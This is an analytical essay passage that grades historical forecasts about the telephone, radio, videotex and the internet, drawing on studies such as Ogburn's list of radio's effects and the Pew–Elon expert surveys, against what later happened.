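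Etiquette experts thought "Hello", Thomas Edison's preferred telephone greeting, was crude. In 1901 Annie Randall White ruled that inviting someone to dinner by telephone was "never excusable" except among very intimate friends, as Smithsonian Magazine recounts. She expected the old norm to hold, but callers ignored her and arranged weekly "visiting" calls. *Why Social Media Is Like The Telephone Circa 1915* (Rourke, 2009) quotes a professor who complained that the telephone let the neighbours turn his leisure into "a series of interruptions". He was not forecasting, but he had noticed that being reachable was becoming an obligation, and the conflict he described outlasted him by a century.

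### Upheavals that never came

People also predicted many changes from the telephone that did not happen. Graham Rayman collected many of these predictions when people were having the same arguments about the internet. *Scientific American* in 1881 expected a "kinship of humanity". Others thought that regional dialects would fade, that letter-writing would end, and that historians would soon not need written records. The Knights of Columbus, a Catholic fraternal society, worried that the telephone would make people lazy, break up home life and stop friends from visiting each other. The sociologist Charles Horton Cooley thought it would weaken local ties in favour of national ones.

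Claude Fischer tested claims of this kind in *America Calling* (1992), which follows the telephone to 1940. He studied three California towns, used statistics from census and voting records, and interviewed elderly residents. He concluded that the telephone "did not radically alter American ways of life" (quoted in Rayman) and that Americans used it to pursue their existing ways of life more vigorously.

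This finding complicates the usual verdict on forecasters. If the telephone changed household life little, the people who failed to predict great changes there were right, and the people who thought hardest about society did worst. The finding also explains the industry's error about conversation. People had always liked to stay in touch, as the passage reprinted in LIRNEasia's *ICTs and loneliness* (2012) puts it, and they used both the telephone and the car for that, although the companies were selling them for other purposes. The companies would have done better to ask what their customers already enjoyed.

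Fischer's conclusion has several limits. According to Rayman, Fischer held that nobody could prove the predicted changes had occurred, which is weaker than showing that they had not. The *Book Review* questions how he selected documents for his sample. His evidence also comes mainly from towns and households, and some of the telephone's clearest effects were elsewhere. By 1894, for example, brokers in Boston knew New York share prices as soon as the traders in New York did, and business began to move to Boston. The New York Stock Exchange then banned telephones from its floor. Messengers had to carry prices to an area outside, which gave the traders inside a lead of about thirty seconds and brought the business back. Carey uses this story as an example of how the control of time replaces the control of distance. It also shows an established institution changing its rules to cancel an effect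 that a forecaster might reasonably have predicted.

Fischer's result may also depend on the length of time studied. Hamill (2010), who studied the telegraph to India and the early British telephone network, borrowed from economics the distinction between short-term and long-term effects. She concluded that people first use a new medium with the contacts they already have, and develop new practices in the longer run. Fischer's study covers about sixty years of telephone service, but it ends before most of what later generations did with the telephone, including carrying it everywhere.

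### Radio

People in the industry seem to have expected radio to be a private messaging service, though the evidence is thinner than the usual story suggests. According to *American Heritage*, a businessman told the inventor Lee de Forest in about 1907 that a single room would hold all the radiotelephone equipment the country would ever need. The remark makes sense if he was thinking of a substitute for telegraph cables. John Carty's speech about a world telephone, in February 1920, is better evidence, since he too treated wireless as a means of conversation. The first American broadcasting station opened nine months later.

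Broadcasting grew too fast for anyone to plan it. Herman Hettinger, a merchandising specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, described its growth in the American Academy of Political and Social Science's *Radio* (1935). Americans had about 60,000 receiving sets in 1922 and 6.5 million in 1927. Electrical shops, department stores and churches set up stations to profit from the novelty, and well-known artists performed for free. Listeners cared more about how far away a station was than about its programmes. The first advertisement aired in 1923, and the first permanent national network formed in late 1926. Congress passed a law to regulate broadcasting in 1927, and by the following year the number of stations had fallen from 732 to 606. Advertisers' spending on the national networks rose from $3.8 million in 1927 to $39.1 million in 1932, through the worst of the Depression. By 1935 broadcasting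 had a new regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, and two network companies had ties to about 30 percent of stations and 65 percent of broadcasting capacity.

The psychologists Hadley Cantril and Gordon Allport made their forecasts with all this in view. In *The Psychology of Radio* (1935), they wrote that the scientists who first mastered radio could not have foreseen how far they were "placing public opinion and private taste at the mercy of entrepreneurs". That is probably too generous to the scientists, since newspapers already depended on advertising and a telephone news service in Budapest had sold it by the second. Cantril and Allport arrived at their own predictions partly by going through a list of radio's effects that the sociologist William Ogburn had helped to draw up. They expected radio to abolish distinctions between town and country, lessen the distance between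 people with and without a college education, and discourage prejudice. They called it "by nature a powerful agent of democracy" and "inherently" a foe of fascism.

The Nazis had controlled German radio for two years by then, and the two psychologists described the regime's evening broadcasts in the same chapter. They argued that dictators who used radio were "perverting the natural properties" of it, which meant that no amount of fascist broadcasting could count against their forecast. Their own reasoning should have made them doubt it. They thought that millions of people hearing the same voice at the same moment would come to think and feel alike, that radio reduced every question to two sides, and that in practice it often aired only one. Such a medium would suit a dictator at least as well as a democrat, so they were right about the kind of effect radio would have but wrong to expect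 it to favour democrats. Hettinger was less hopeful about the medium itself and came closer. He called it a propaganda agency "par excellence" and wrote that the state in Germany and Russia was using it to indoctrinate the public.

Cantril and Allport were more careful about education. They wrote that radio would become an educational force of the first magnitude when educators had better methods and educational programmes had more money. Those conditions needed forecasting too. Hettinger estimated that a government service as good as the American one would cost taxpayers $70 million to $150 million a year, and he praised advertisers for sparing them this expense. But advertisers were paying for large audiences, and Cantril and Allport had noticed that a broadcaster who wants to please everyone avoids subtlety and controversy and aims at the average listener.

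They also had evidence that few forecasters of radio's power had. When a well-known evangelist came to Boston, the organisers filled one hall and put the overflow in another directly below, where people heard him through a loudspeaker. When he asked everyone who was glad he was in town to raise a hand, an observer on the stairs between the halls saw nearly 1,500 hands go up in the upper hall and two in the lower. The collection brought in silver and banknotes upstairs, and copper and nickel downstairs. This was a single evening, and the keenest supporters may have come early enough to get seats upstairs. Still, it suggests that a speaker moves a crowd much less when people can only hear him. People who feared a "wizard seated in a central palace of broadcasting", in the book's phrase, might have lowered their estimate of his powers.

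### What a case history can establish

Radio's history allows a comparison between countries that the telegraph and telephone histories mostly don't. By 1935 countries had built different institutions around the same equipment. Germany and Russia had state propaganda services, Britain had a semi-governmental monopoly, Canada had a similar system that accepted advertising, Australia had public and private systems that competed for listeners, and the United States had commercial networks. So the technology alone can't have determined who would own broadcasting or pay for it. Whether a 1920 forecast such as "radio will educate the people" or "radio will serve the advertiser" came true would have depended mostly on the country.

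Most case histories follow one society, where many things change at once, so the effect of any one technology is hard to isolate. In *Television* (1974), the critic Raymond Williams complained that people discuss the "effects" of television without asking whether it is reasonable to call any technology a cause. The same doubt applies to the grain exchanges and the time zones, which canals and railroads did much to bring about. One period text, reprinted in NCpedia's *Primary Source*, credits the telephone with doing "as much as any other factor" to make America strong and united. The writer's evidence was that the villages around him felt more united once they had telephones. Pool, who spent years grading telephone forecasts, thought that "postdiction is almost as hard as prediction".

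A single case can refute a sweeping claim, but it can't show how often forecasters were right. One good forecast in print is enough to disprove the claim that "nobody foresaw" an effect, and one search of the newspapers was enough to expose the Western Union memo. The anonymous writer of 1857 looks shrewd because Carey found him already knowing how the British used the cable. Other people were writing about telegraphs to India in the 1850s, and some of them must have been just as confident and entirely wrong, but Carey had no reason to quote them.

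## Studies that set out to forecast social effects

Carey could choose which old forecasts of the telegraph to quote. A few researchers wrote whole studies, which are harder to quote selectively. They started with the home, the church or the law and asked what a new medium would do to it. These researchers should have been the most likely to foresee changes in norms and institutions. If they did no better than the engineers, it would be hard to reject the usual verdict that forecasters missed such changes.

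### Radio's 150 effects

William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, directed research for the President's Research Committee on Social Trends, which President Hoover set up to study how American society was changing. The committee's two-volume report, *Recent social trends in the United States* (1933), went through six printings in a year, according to Kirkus Reviews. Ogburn wrote the chapter on inventions with S. Colum Gilfillan, who had forecast the home theatre as a young man. The chapter lists 150 effects of radio, and Godin (2010) reprints the list in *Innovation Without the Word*.

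The two men chose inventions to study for their social importance rather than their mechanical ingenuity. They thought that an invention has many effects and that each can cause others. Ogburn later distinguished the use of an invention from its effects. One car on a city street has no particular social effect, he wrote, but tens of thousands crossing at a junction cause injuries, and the injuries lead to campaigns for safety. Producers and users change their habits quickly. Governments, churches and families change later and partly for other reasons, so their changes are harder to trace to the invention.

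Ogburn and Gilfillan sorted radio's effects under eleven headings. Government and politics has the most entries, with 25, compared with 14 for entertainment and 10 for transport. They noted that radio had given government a new regulatory job, started legal disputes over the right to the air, and let executives put pressure on legislatures by appealing to the public. They also recorded emerging norms. Homes and dormitories had made rules against late hours, some places had banned radios in cars, listeners were irritated by excessive advertising, and writing letters to celebrities had become common. People also told them that politicians felt more bound by campaign promises made on the air.

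Most of these entries record what had already happened or what others reported, often with a "perhaps" or an "it is said", rather than forecasting anything. The two men measured none of it. Still, American broadcasting was about twelve years old, and noticing such things that early was an achievement. The telephone companies had taken about forty years to accept sociable calls.

### How the list has aged

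The chapter, published in January 1933, observed that high officials who broadcast seemed less distant and more familiar. Two months later Franklin Roosevelt gave the first of his "fireside chats", and he went on to use radio to build public support for his policies.

The first entries on the list, about peoples growing more alike and regional cultures fading, were less distinctive. *Radio and the Imagined Community* (2012) describes cultural unity as the main expectation of early broadcasting, and often an explicit goal. Whatever unity followed is also hard to attribute to radio. About 30 million Europeans migrated to the United States between 1850 and 1920, according to Russo, an economist who studies early radio. Congress then sharply restricted immigration in the 1920s, so Americans would probably have grown more alike even without broadcasts.

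The entries on political speech have aged worst. Ogburn and Gilfillan thought that radio lessened appeals to local prejudice and made campaign speeches more logical, presumably because a speaker with a national audience has less to gain from one town's grudges. But that assumes prejudices are local. By 1938 Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest with a huge national audience, was attacking Jews on the air.

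They were more careful than Cantril and Allport about democracy. They called radio a "democratizing agency" only because political programmes had to suit many kinds of people at once, and they recorded that it had also spread nationalist rumour and propaganda. Later research suggested that both the hope and the fear were exaggerated. *Communication, Mass*, an encyclopedia article, reports that studies during and after the Second World War found that hostile propaganda worked only within narrow limits, and that mass persuasion mattered less to dictators once they had seized power.

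Many of the other entries, such as "Newspaper advertising affected" and "Nature of campaign costs affected", can't be wrong because they don't give the direction of the change. Gilfillan later defined an invention's effect as what remains after subtracting what people would have done without it, using substitutes. Hardly any of the 150 entries could meet that definition, because nobody had estimated what Americans would have done without radio. The entry on falling piano sales reflects this gap with the remark that radio "may be a factor".

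Ogburn knew about this difficulty. In 1937 he wrote that it was often easy to identify the direction of an invention's push but hard to say whether the push would be significant or negligible. He later tried to quantify an invention's influence. In his example, the invention is one of four influences on a first change, and that change is one of six influences on a second. He put the invention's share of the second change at one in ten. Multiplying the shares gives one in twenty-four, so even his estimate overstated the invention's influence.

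He was also cautious about products. The 1933 list describes small newspapers sent by radio facsimile, which never caught on, as "an experiment yet". *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, from Litwin Books, quotes a 1947 article in which he still didn't know how much people would use them, since a newspaper printed centrally and delivered by hand was a cheap substitute.

Ogburn's habit of examining society one area at a time is a good way to avoid omissions. In 1946 he looked for the effects of aviation in 21 areas, including religion, crime and the family. The sociologist Daniel Bell, quoted by Caslon Analytics, drily called this an exhaustive list for a single cause. Such a list shows readers where to look for effects but doesn't help them identify the three or four that will matter.

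### The electronic household of 1998

Half a century after Ogburn's chapter, the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation, carried out a technology assessment for the US National Science Foundation. *Teletext and Videotex in the United States* (Tydeman, Lipinski and colleagues, 1982) covered teletext, a one-way service, and videotex, a two-way service that also let households send messages, shop or bank.

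The forecasters estimated how fast the services would spread and looked for "transformative effects" in the home, the marketplace, the office and politics, meaning side effects on the scale of television's influence on children or the car's influence on the design of cities. They described an American household of 1998 in some detail. They also considered the industry, and the Institute for the Future had held a policy workshop on technical standards in 1981.

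Forecasters had little to extrapolate from. According to Library Technology Guides (1982), Americans were running more than 50 experiments with the two technologies. The most widely used teletext service, captions for people with impaired hearing, reached an estimated 40,000 households, about one in 2,000 US households.

From this base the team predicted that 40 percent of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century, according to a New York Times story reprinted in HUMAN-NETS Digest (1982), an early online discussion list. Walton (1982), in *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*, gives a similar figure for one-way teletext by the early 1990s. Neither service came close to these figures, mainly because both were slow and lacked common standards, as Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today’s digital world* explains. But in August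 2000 the US Commerce Department found that about 42 percent of American households had internet access, so the team's figure was almost exactly right for a network it had not forecast. Some of that was surely luck, but it also suggests that the team judged demand for such services better than it judged the equipment.

The table grades ten of the team's claims against what has happened in the United States since, including well after 1998.

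| Claim about life around 1998 | Reported by | What happened | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 percent of homes will have two-way videotex by 2000 | HUMAN-NETS Digest | About 42 percent had the internet instead | Wrong platform, right size |
| Households will get news made to their own tastes, with no need for objectivity | Pew Research Center | Feeds now choose news for each reader, though many newsrooms still try to be objective | Mostly right |
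| Information about a household's habits will flow out of the home | Pew Research Center | Websites, phones and televisions collect it constantly | Right |
| Much more work will be done at home, outside fixed hours | Pew Research Center | About 3 percent of workers were based at home in 2000 and about 14 percent in 2023, after a pandemic | Right kind, more than twenty years late |
| People will form groups by interest, and ties to traditional peers may break down | Pew Research Center | Such groups are everywhere, but it is unclear that they broke the older ties | Half right |
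| Home banking will make branches matter less and produce national "super banks" | Pew Research Center | Branch numbers rose until about 2009 and then fell; a 1994 law let banks branch across state lines | Right, but late and partly from another cause |
| Elderly people working from home may bring back the extended family | HUMAN-NETS Digest | More Americans live with several generations, largely because of housing costs and immigration | Right outcome, wrong cause |
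| Children will get much of their socialisation through networks, not school | Walton | They get a great deal online, but nearly all still go to school | Right direction, too large |
| Voters will regularly settle routine questions by electronic referendum | Pew Research Center | No American state does this | Wrong |
| Networks of voters may end the two-party system | Pew Research Center | The same two parties hold nearly every seat in Congress | Wrong |

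The proportion of good grades is weak evidence about the whole book, which runs to more than 300 pages, because journalists and Pew's writers had picked out the most striking claims. The kinds of error are more informative. The team was good at forecasting what individuals and companies would do with cheap information, but bad at forecasting what voters would do under existing electoral rules.

Tydeman and colleagues' remark about objectivity is the best forecast of a norm in the book, or at least in the parts that others have quoted. Carey traced the norm of neutral reporting partly to news agencies, whose stories had to suit newspapers of opposing parties. Tydeman and colleagues in effect applied the same reasoning in reverse. Once a computer can compile a different bulletin for every household, stories no longer have to suit everyone, and a commercial reason for neutrality disappears.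 They wrote this about fourteen years before the first American cable channel built around partisan opinion found a mass audience.

As far as the press reports show, the prediction about parties had no such reasoning behind it. The team argued that if networks made it easy to organise, voters would put up hundreds of slates of candidates. But most American elections give the seat to the candidate with the most votes, so a slate that attracts 10 percent of the vote everywhere wins no seats. Easier organising has mostly helped outsiders fight for control of the two existing parties. The team did expect institutions to resist change in education. They thought school bureaucracies would be strong enough to fight the electronic classroom, and that the "back-to-basics" movement might be an early sign of this. They don't seem to have applied the same reasoning to elections.

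Lauren Weinstein, a computer specialist working on a teletext project, answered the press story on the discussion list within days. He thought advertisers wanted more room and better graphics than the services offered. Information providers in Britain were charging prices that only businesses would pay. He also thought households, which had one telephone line, would not want to tie it up for hours. Most trials had given users the service free, so they provided little evidence of whether people would pay for it. He used the equipment himself but doubted he would have paid for it as an average consumer.

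Weinstein was right about videotex. He also saw that pay-as-you-go services could divide people who could afford access from people who couldn't, which became a large public issue in the 1990s. But a reader who took his advice and laughed off the study would have dismissed its warnings about household data along with its sales forecast. Tydeman and colleagues had called advertising the "key driving force" behind adoption. Advertisers did not help videotex, but they later paid for much of the web, partly in exchange for the data that the team had worried about.

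Canada's Department of Communications (1983) also commissioned a study of the likely social and economic effects of Telidon, a videotex system developed in its own laboratories. The study used results from field trials. The department was promoting Telidon while assessing it, which put anyone asked whether the public would want the system in an awkward position.

### Reasoning from what stays scarce

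Other scholars made forecasts about society without describing a future household. They picked something a new technology would leave unchanged and asked what would happen when the things around it became plentiful.

In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. People have only so many waking hours, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". A new computer system therefore helps an organisation only if it takes in more information than it passes on. Simon's example was the US State Department, which planned to cope with floods of cables during a crisis by buying faster printers. This would only have moved the backlog from the machine room to the diplomats' desks.

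Simon correctly predicted a social effect of devices he had never seen, but he was much worse at predicting machines, even one he was helping to invent. In 1958 he and Allen Newell wrote that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. When he wrote about filters, he was thinking of managers, who would want them to save time. He doesn't seem to have considered that a company could earn money by building filters to hold people's attention, and such companies now supply most of the filters people use.

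The US Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that worked for Congress, started from an existing rule in *Intellectual Property Rights in an Age of Electronics and Information* (1986). Copyright law had worked well enough because copying had needed expensive equipment, so publishers could find infringers and sue them. The agency pointed out that cheap copying would move infringement into private homes, where copyright owners could not see it, and that enforcing the law there would mean intruding on people's privacy or putting technical locks on the works. John Perry Barlow started from the same fact about copying a few years later and decided that the law was finished, whereas the agency concluded only that the old means of enforcement would fail and that Congress would have to choose new ones.

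This held up well. After the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, record companies sued some 30,000 individuals, many of whom had thought they were doing nothing unusual. The agency had found evidence of that norm in a 1989 survey. About four in ten Americans over the age of ten had taped recorded music in the past year, and most people thought it acceptable to copy a recording for their own use. Forecasters can sometimes learn how people will use a new technology by asking how they use the existing one.

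Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar argument mathematically in *Electronic Communities* (1996). In their model, each person can keep up with only a limited number of contacts, however many people the network can reach. Suppose an orchid grower has time for ten contacts and lives in a town where one person in ten also grows orchids. If she must choose among her neighbours at random, about one of her contacts will be an orchid grower. Once distance stops mattering, she can choose ten orchid growers, which makes her circle less varied and deprives her neighbours of her company.

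A person who prefers variety can use the same network to find a more varied circle than her town could offer. Because the result depends on what people want, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson made a conditional forecast, saying only that greater access would not necessarily keep the internet from splitting people into separate camps. They applied the idea to scientists, who might work with distant colleagues in their own speciality and stop talking to the department down the corridor. The 1982 team had predicted classes of people based on shared interests, but gave no mechanism that anyone could check.

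Cass Sunstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked what such choices would do to democracy. In *Republic.com* (2001) he argued that citizens need to encounter views they did not choose and to have some experiences in common, as newspapers and broadcasters had unintentionally provided. A perfectly personalised newspaper would remove both. He cited psychological evidence that like-minded people who discuss an issue together tend to end up with more extreme views. He also looked at 60 political websites and found that only nine linked to sites with opposing views, while 35 linked to sites on their own side. Whether online media have polarised people is still disputed, and a sample of 60 sites could not have settled it. But Sunstein had set out the steps from use to consequence, so other researchers could test each one.

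### The problem of hindsight

All four works are famous partly because later events seemed to confirm them. Nobody has collected the forecasts that reasoned from a scarce resource and came out wrong, so the success rate of such reasoning is unknown. William Preece's 1878 argument about errand boys was one of the failures, since errand boys did not stay plentiful. Weinstein's argument rested on slow connections and single telephone lines, and both limits disappeared within about twenty years.

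The method therefore works only if the forecaster chooses a limit that will last. The number of hours in a day is a safe choice. A law is less safe because legislatures can change it, so the Office of Technology Assessment was wise to treat Congress as part of the problem. The cost of transmission was a bad choice in 1982 and would have been in almost any year since. This is easier to see in hindsight, but forecasters could have seen it at the time, since Kahn and Wiener were already forecasting cheap communication in 1967.

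The idea behind Simon's argument was also not new. Some twenty years earlier, Siepmann, writing about radio, had compared the mind to a stomach with limited powers of digestion and feared that radio would give people "a surfeit of stimulus, of information, and suggestion" that might do more harm than good. A reader of both men in 1971 might reasonably have asked why the glut of the 1940s had not caused more trouble. The argument identifies what will be scarce but gives very little indication of when the shortage will begin to cause harm.

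Ogburn and Gilfillan's list is less affected by hindsight because all of it survives, including the entries on astrology fads and a small stimulus to dancing. It is the fairest sample of the group and also the least impressive, possibly because hindsight makes the others look better.

### What governments did with the studies

Ogburn believed that studies like his would be useful because inventions spread slowly, which would give governments time to prepare. He and Gilfillan estimated that an invention typically took 33 years to go from an idea to a product ready for sale. He also thought that effects were easier to predict where several inventions pushed the same institution in the same direction. In 1937 he directed a second government study, *Technological Trends and National Policy*. According to Time's *Whither Technology?*, President Roosevelt took the 450,000-word document on a weekend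 cruise down the Potomac. Godin recounts that the study recommended a planning board that would continue after the study ended, science committees across the federal departments and a review of patents. Congress abolished the national planning board in 1943.

The radio list drew more attention, though not as a warning. A defender of commercial broadcasting wrote in Education by Radio (1933) that Hoover's committee had found 150 ways in which radio had contributed to the progress of the nation and added to people's comfort and happiness. But the 150 effects included lost jobs in the phonograph industry, nationalist propaganda and irritation with advertising. Ogburn and Gilfillan had kept their list neutral, which made it easy to quote as praise.

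Tydeman and colleagues urged policymakers to deal with privacy early. In 1984 Congress limited what cable companies could do with their subscribers' personal information, but the study may have had little to do with it, since others had been raising the same worry about two-way cable. No comparable general law covered websites when the internet reached 40 percent of homes. Sunstein had suggested that the government might consider requiring partisan websites to link to opposing views. Legislators did not take up the idea, and he dropped it in a later edition of his book.

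The Office of Technology Assessment had the best chance of being heard, since Congress was its only client. In 1992 Congress put a levy on digital audio recorders and required them to block copies of copies, and in 1998 it banned breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. Record companies and film studios had lobbied hard for such rules, so the agency's advice may have had little influence. The agency could not have advised on the 1998 law, because Congress had closed it in 1995 to save about $22 million a year.

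## Expert surveys about the internet, compared with what happened

Forecasters who wrote studies chose their own questions, so their forecasts are hard to compare. In September 2004 the Pew Internet & American Life Project, a research group in Washington, and Elon University asked more than a thousand people about the same set of statements on the next ten years. They ran similar surveys every few years, and Elon ran one on AI in 2026. The 2004 statements covered the years to 2014 and the 2010 statements covered the years to 2020, so anyone can now check both against what happened.

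### Who answered, and what "agree" meant

For their survey *The Future of the Internet*, Fox, Anderson and Rainie (2005) emailed just under 1,000 people, starting with 200 well-known figures from Elon University's collection of early predictions, and asked them to pass the invitation on. 1,286 people took part. About half had been online since before 1993, roughly a third were at universities, and another third worked for companies or consulting firms.

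About 7 percent of the email addresses didn't work, so even if everyone else on the list had replied, at least a quarter of the respondents would have been people the organisers had not chosen. The real share was probably much higher. The survey's opening page had a code for people without an invitation. Some respondents were experts, including Vint Cerf, Esther Dyson and Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet. But the sample was not random, and Fox and colleagues warn that nobody can compute a margin of error or apply the results to any wider group.

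Respondents could agree with a statement, disagree or "challenge" it, and could add comments. Between 15 and 20 percent skipped each statement, and the published percentages count them in the total. The 52 percent who agreed that nine in ten Americans would have fast connections at home were therefore about two-thirds of those who answered.

Most of the statements also combined several claims. Elon University explains that the organisers did this on purpose, to provoke discussion. It did, but it also made the votes harder to interpret. Suppose a respondent thought it 70 percent likely that most people would filter out opposing views, and 60 percent likely that such filtering would polarise politics if it happened. She thinks each claim is likely, but the combination has only a 42 percent chance, so she should vote against it. Low support for a combined statement is therefore weak evidence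 that respondents doubted its parts. One respondent complained that the statements usually ran from A to B to C, and asked what he should do if he expected A and B but not C.

### Expected change by institution

Survey respondents also rated how much change the internet would bring to eleven institutions and activities by 2014, on a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (radical). News and publishing came first, with an average of 8.46, and a third of respondents gave it a 10. Education followed with 7.98, then workplaces (7.84), medicine (7.63), politics and government (7.39), the arts (7.18), international relations (6.74), the military (6.53), families (6.24) and neighbourhoods (6.16). Religion came last, with 4.69.

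The respondents were right about news. American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $48 billion in 2004 to about $20 billion in 2014. Jordi Barrat i Esteve, a researcher on electronic voting, sensibly explained the ranking by saying that institutions that mainly exchange information would change most, and that religion was a personal matter.

Education changed much less than the respondents predicted, and they had good reason to expect that. When Fox and colleagues asked what had surprised them about the previous decade, many named how little schools and colleges had changed. Gary Bachula, who had worked on a high-speed research network, wrote that they had resisted change more than he would have predicted ten years earlier, but he still expected an "avalanche" once an old university moved. As a group, the respondents repeated the earlier forecast of large changes in education,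 with a later date.

Religion is harder to judge. Respondents expected it to change least, but the share of American adults who belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque fell from about 70 percent in 1999 to 47 percent in 2020. The internet may have had little to do with this decline, since younger generations were already less religious. One respondent objected to the whole question, arguing that the internet does not "bring" change to institutions because they shape it themselves.

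### The statements and the outcomes

The table covers all 14 statements from 2004 and the main institutional question from each of two later surveys. The share agreeing is out of all respondents. A statement that made several claims is graded as a whole.

| Statement | Kind | Agreed | What happened | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 percent of Americans will have fast home connections by 2014 | Product | 52% | About 70 percent of adults had them | Too high |
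| Independent creative work will circulate free online and win wide attention | Channel | 54% | YouTube, launched in 2005, passed a billion monthly users in 2013 | Right |
| All media will arrive by internet, and computers will displace the television | Channel | 53% | Streaming spread, largely to televisions | Half right |
| Nearly all users will still find it easy to share files anonymously | Channel | 50% | It was still possible, but many had moved to legal streaming | Half right |
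| Most students will spend part of the school day in virtual classes | Channel | 57% | Few schoolchildren did; about 28 percent of college students took any course online | Wrong |
| More than half of American votes will be cast online, raising turnout | Channel | 32% | Almost nobody voted online | Wrong |
| A devastating attack will hit the network or the power grid | Event | 66% | Many costly attacks, but none disabled either | Wrong as worded |
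| Networked devices will bring more surveillance and more arrests | Effect | 59% | Police came to use phone location data routinely | Right |
| Work and leisure will blur, sharply altering family life | Effect | 56% | Email followed people home, but few worked there full-time | Too vague |
| Groups of zealots will grow | Effect | 48% | American hate groups rose in number and then fell | Unclear |
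| Civic involvement will increase substantially | Effect | 42% | Volunteering fell from 28.8 to 25.3 percent of adults, and union membership from 12.5 to 11.1 percent of workers | Wrong |
| Online medical resources will ease costs, errors and lack of access | Effect | 39% | Costs rose; access improved mainly through a 2010 law | Mostly wrong |
| Larger social networks will raise trust | Effect | 39% | Networks grew; trust in government fell from 36 to 24 percent, and in news from 44 to about 40 percent | Half right |
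| People will filter out opposing views, which will polarise politics | Effect | 32% | Polarisation grew, but its cause is in dispute | Unsettled |
| Institutions will be more responsive by 2020 (2010 survey) | Effect | 72% | Trust in government was 22 to 25 percent in 2010 and 20 to 27 percent in 2020 | No sign of it |
| Technology will mostly weaken democracy by 2030 (2020 report) | Effect | 49% | Not yet due | None yet |

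The broadband statement was easy to grade because it gave a number and a date, and the respondents got it wrong. Adoption kept rising after 2014, but Telecompetitor, a trade publication, reports that only 80 percent of Americans subscribed in 2023 and 78 percent in 2025. Among households earning less than $30,000 a year, the 2025 figure was 54 percent. Pew Research Center changed the wording of its question several times between 2015 and 2018, so small movements in those years mean little, but the gap between 70 and 90 percent is large. The sceptics in 2004 had identified the obstacle. One thought meeting the forecast would take a public works project like the interstate highways, and another thought it would take a government subsidy.

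The statement about creative work shows how much a record of quotations can mislead. It won a clear majority of votes, but almost everyone who wrote a comment derided the idea that independent work would find a wide audience, calling it "utopian" or "hype". YouTube opened the following year. A historian who had only the comments would wrongly conclude that the experts had not expected independent work to reach a wide audience.

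Of the predictions that failed, the one with the most support was that there would be a devastating attack. Simson Garfinkel, a writer on computer security, asked what "devastating" meant, since he reckoned that such attacks already happened every six to twelve months. By that standard, the prediction was true before anyone voted on it. If "devastating" meant a long blackout or loss of life, it had not come true ten years later.

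Fred Hapgood, a science writer, asked whether the statement meant more zealots or just more groups, and guessed that there would be more groups but no more zealots. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors American extremists, listed 762 hate groups in 2004, 1,018 in 2011 and 784 in 2014, so his guess about groups would have looked better in 2011 than in 2014.

### Trust

The trust statement predicted that people would have far more social contacts, and that society would become more trusting because people could look things up and check them. Facebook had opened to Harvard students a few months before the survey, and by 2014 more than half of American adults used it, so the first prediction was fairly accurate. But the share of Americans who said most people can be trusted was about a third in 2004 and slightly lower in 2014.

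Many respondents accepted the first part and rejected the second. One expected spam, phishing and rumour to cancel any gain. Another observed that trust in an eBay seller doesn't extend to institutions. The best forecast came from Ben Compaine, a consultant to a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thought that more sources could produce confusion and scepticism as easily as trust. According to AP-NORC (2026), a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation, 49 percent of Americans now say it is easy to find factual information, but only 37 percent say it is easy to know whether information is true.

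Trust in institutions fell further. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell 2025) collects polls since 1958 on whether people trust the government in Washington to do what is right at least most of the time. In Pew's own polls, 36 percent did in March 2004, 24 percent in February 2014 and 17 percent in September 2025. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones 2026) reports that a year later, trust in the government's handling of problems and in each of its three branches was at a record low. Trust in newspapers, television and radio fell from 44 percent in 2004 to 28 percent in 2025, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S*. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer 2026) reports that it recovered to 33 percent in 2026.

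The dates don't fit well with blaming the internet for the decline in trust in government. In June 1994, when few Americans were online, only 17 percent trusted the government. By February 2000, when about four in ten homes had internet access, 40 percent did. A researcher looking only at those years might have concluded that the internet was restoring trust. Bell attributes the rise to a growing economy, and the later fall to the Iraq War and the financial crisis.

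Trust also depends heavily on who is in the White House. Between May 2024 and September 2025, the share of Democrats who trusted the government fell from 35 to 9 percent, while the share of Republicans who did rose from 11 to 26 percent. Fischer notes that Republicans' trust in the news media rose from 8 to 22 percent in one year. Swings this large would make a slow effect of technology hard to see.

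The measured change also depends on which polls are compared. The National Election Study, an academic survey, found 46 percent trusting the government in October 2004, and CNN found 14 percent in July 2014, a fall of 32 points. Pew's polls show a fall of 12 points. Trust does not rise under any of these choices, so the forecast was wrong, but it is unclear by how much.

### Responsive institutions by 2020

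The 2010 survey had 895 respondents and often asked them to choose between two opposing statements. According to Elon University's *The Internet packs a punch in the evolution of institutions* (2010), 72 percent agreed that online cooperation would make bureaucracies more efficient and responsive by 2020, and 26 percent were pessimistic. Most respondents hedged, usually by saying change would be slow or uneven.

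Trust in government was about the same at the end of the decade as at the start, but trust is an imperfect measure of responsiveness, since an office can answer quickly and still be disliked. The American Customer Satisfaction Index, which asks people about their dealings with federal agencies, is a closer measure. It stood at about 65 out of 100 in both 2010 and 2020. The pandemic lowered the 2020 score, and scores had been a few points higher in between, but the index never showed the transformation that the majority expected. The forecast was more accurate for businesses, at least in the speed of parcel delivery.

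Some of the minority gave reasons for their doubts that others could check. Jamais Cascio, a futurist, wrote that institutions would adopt online tools to the extent that the tools gave them control over the people they dealt with. Anthony Townsend of the Institute for the Future, which had carried out the videotex study, warned against underestimating the inertia of legal systems. Susan Crawford, a law professor who had just served in the Obama administration, said the experience had made her less optimistic. She expected officials to promise openness and change very little, and said to ask her again in 2020.

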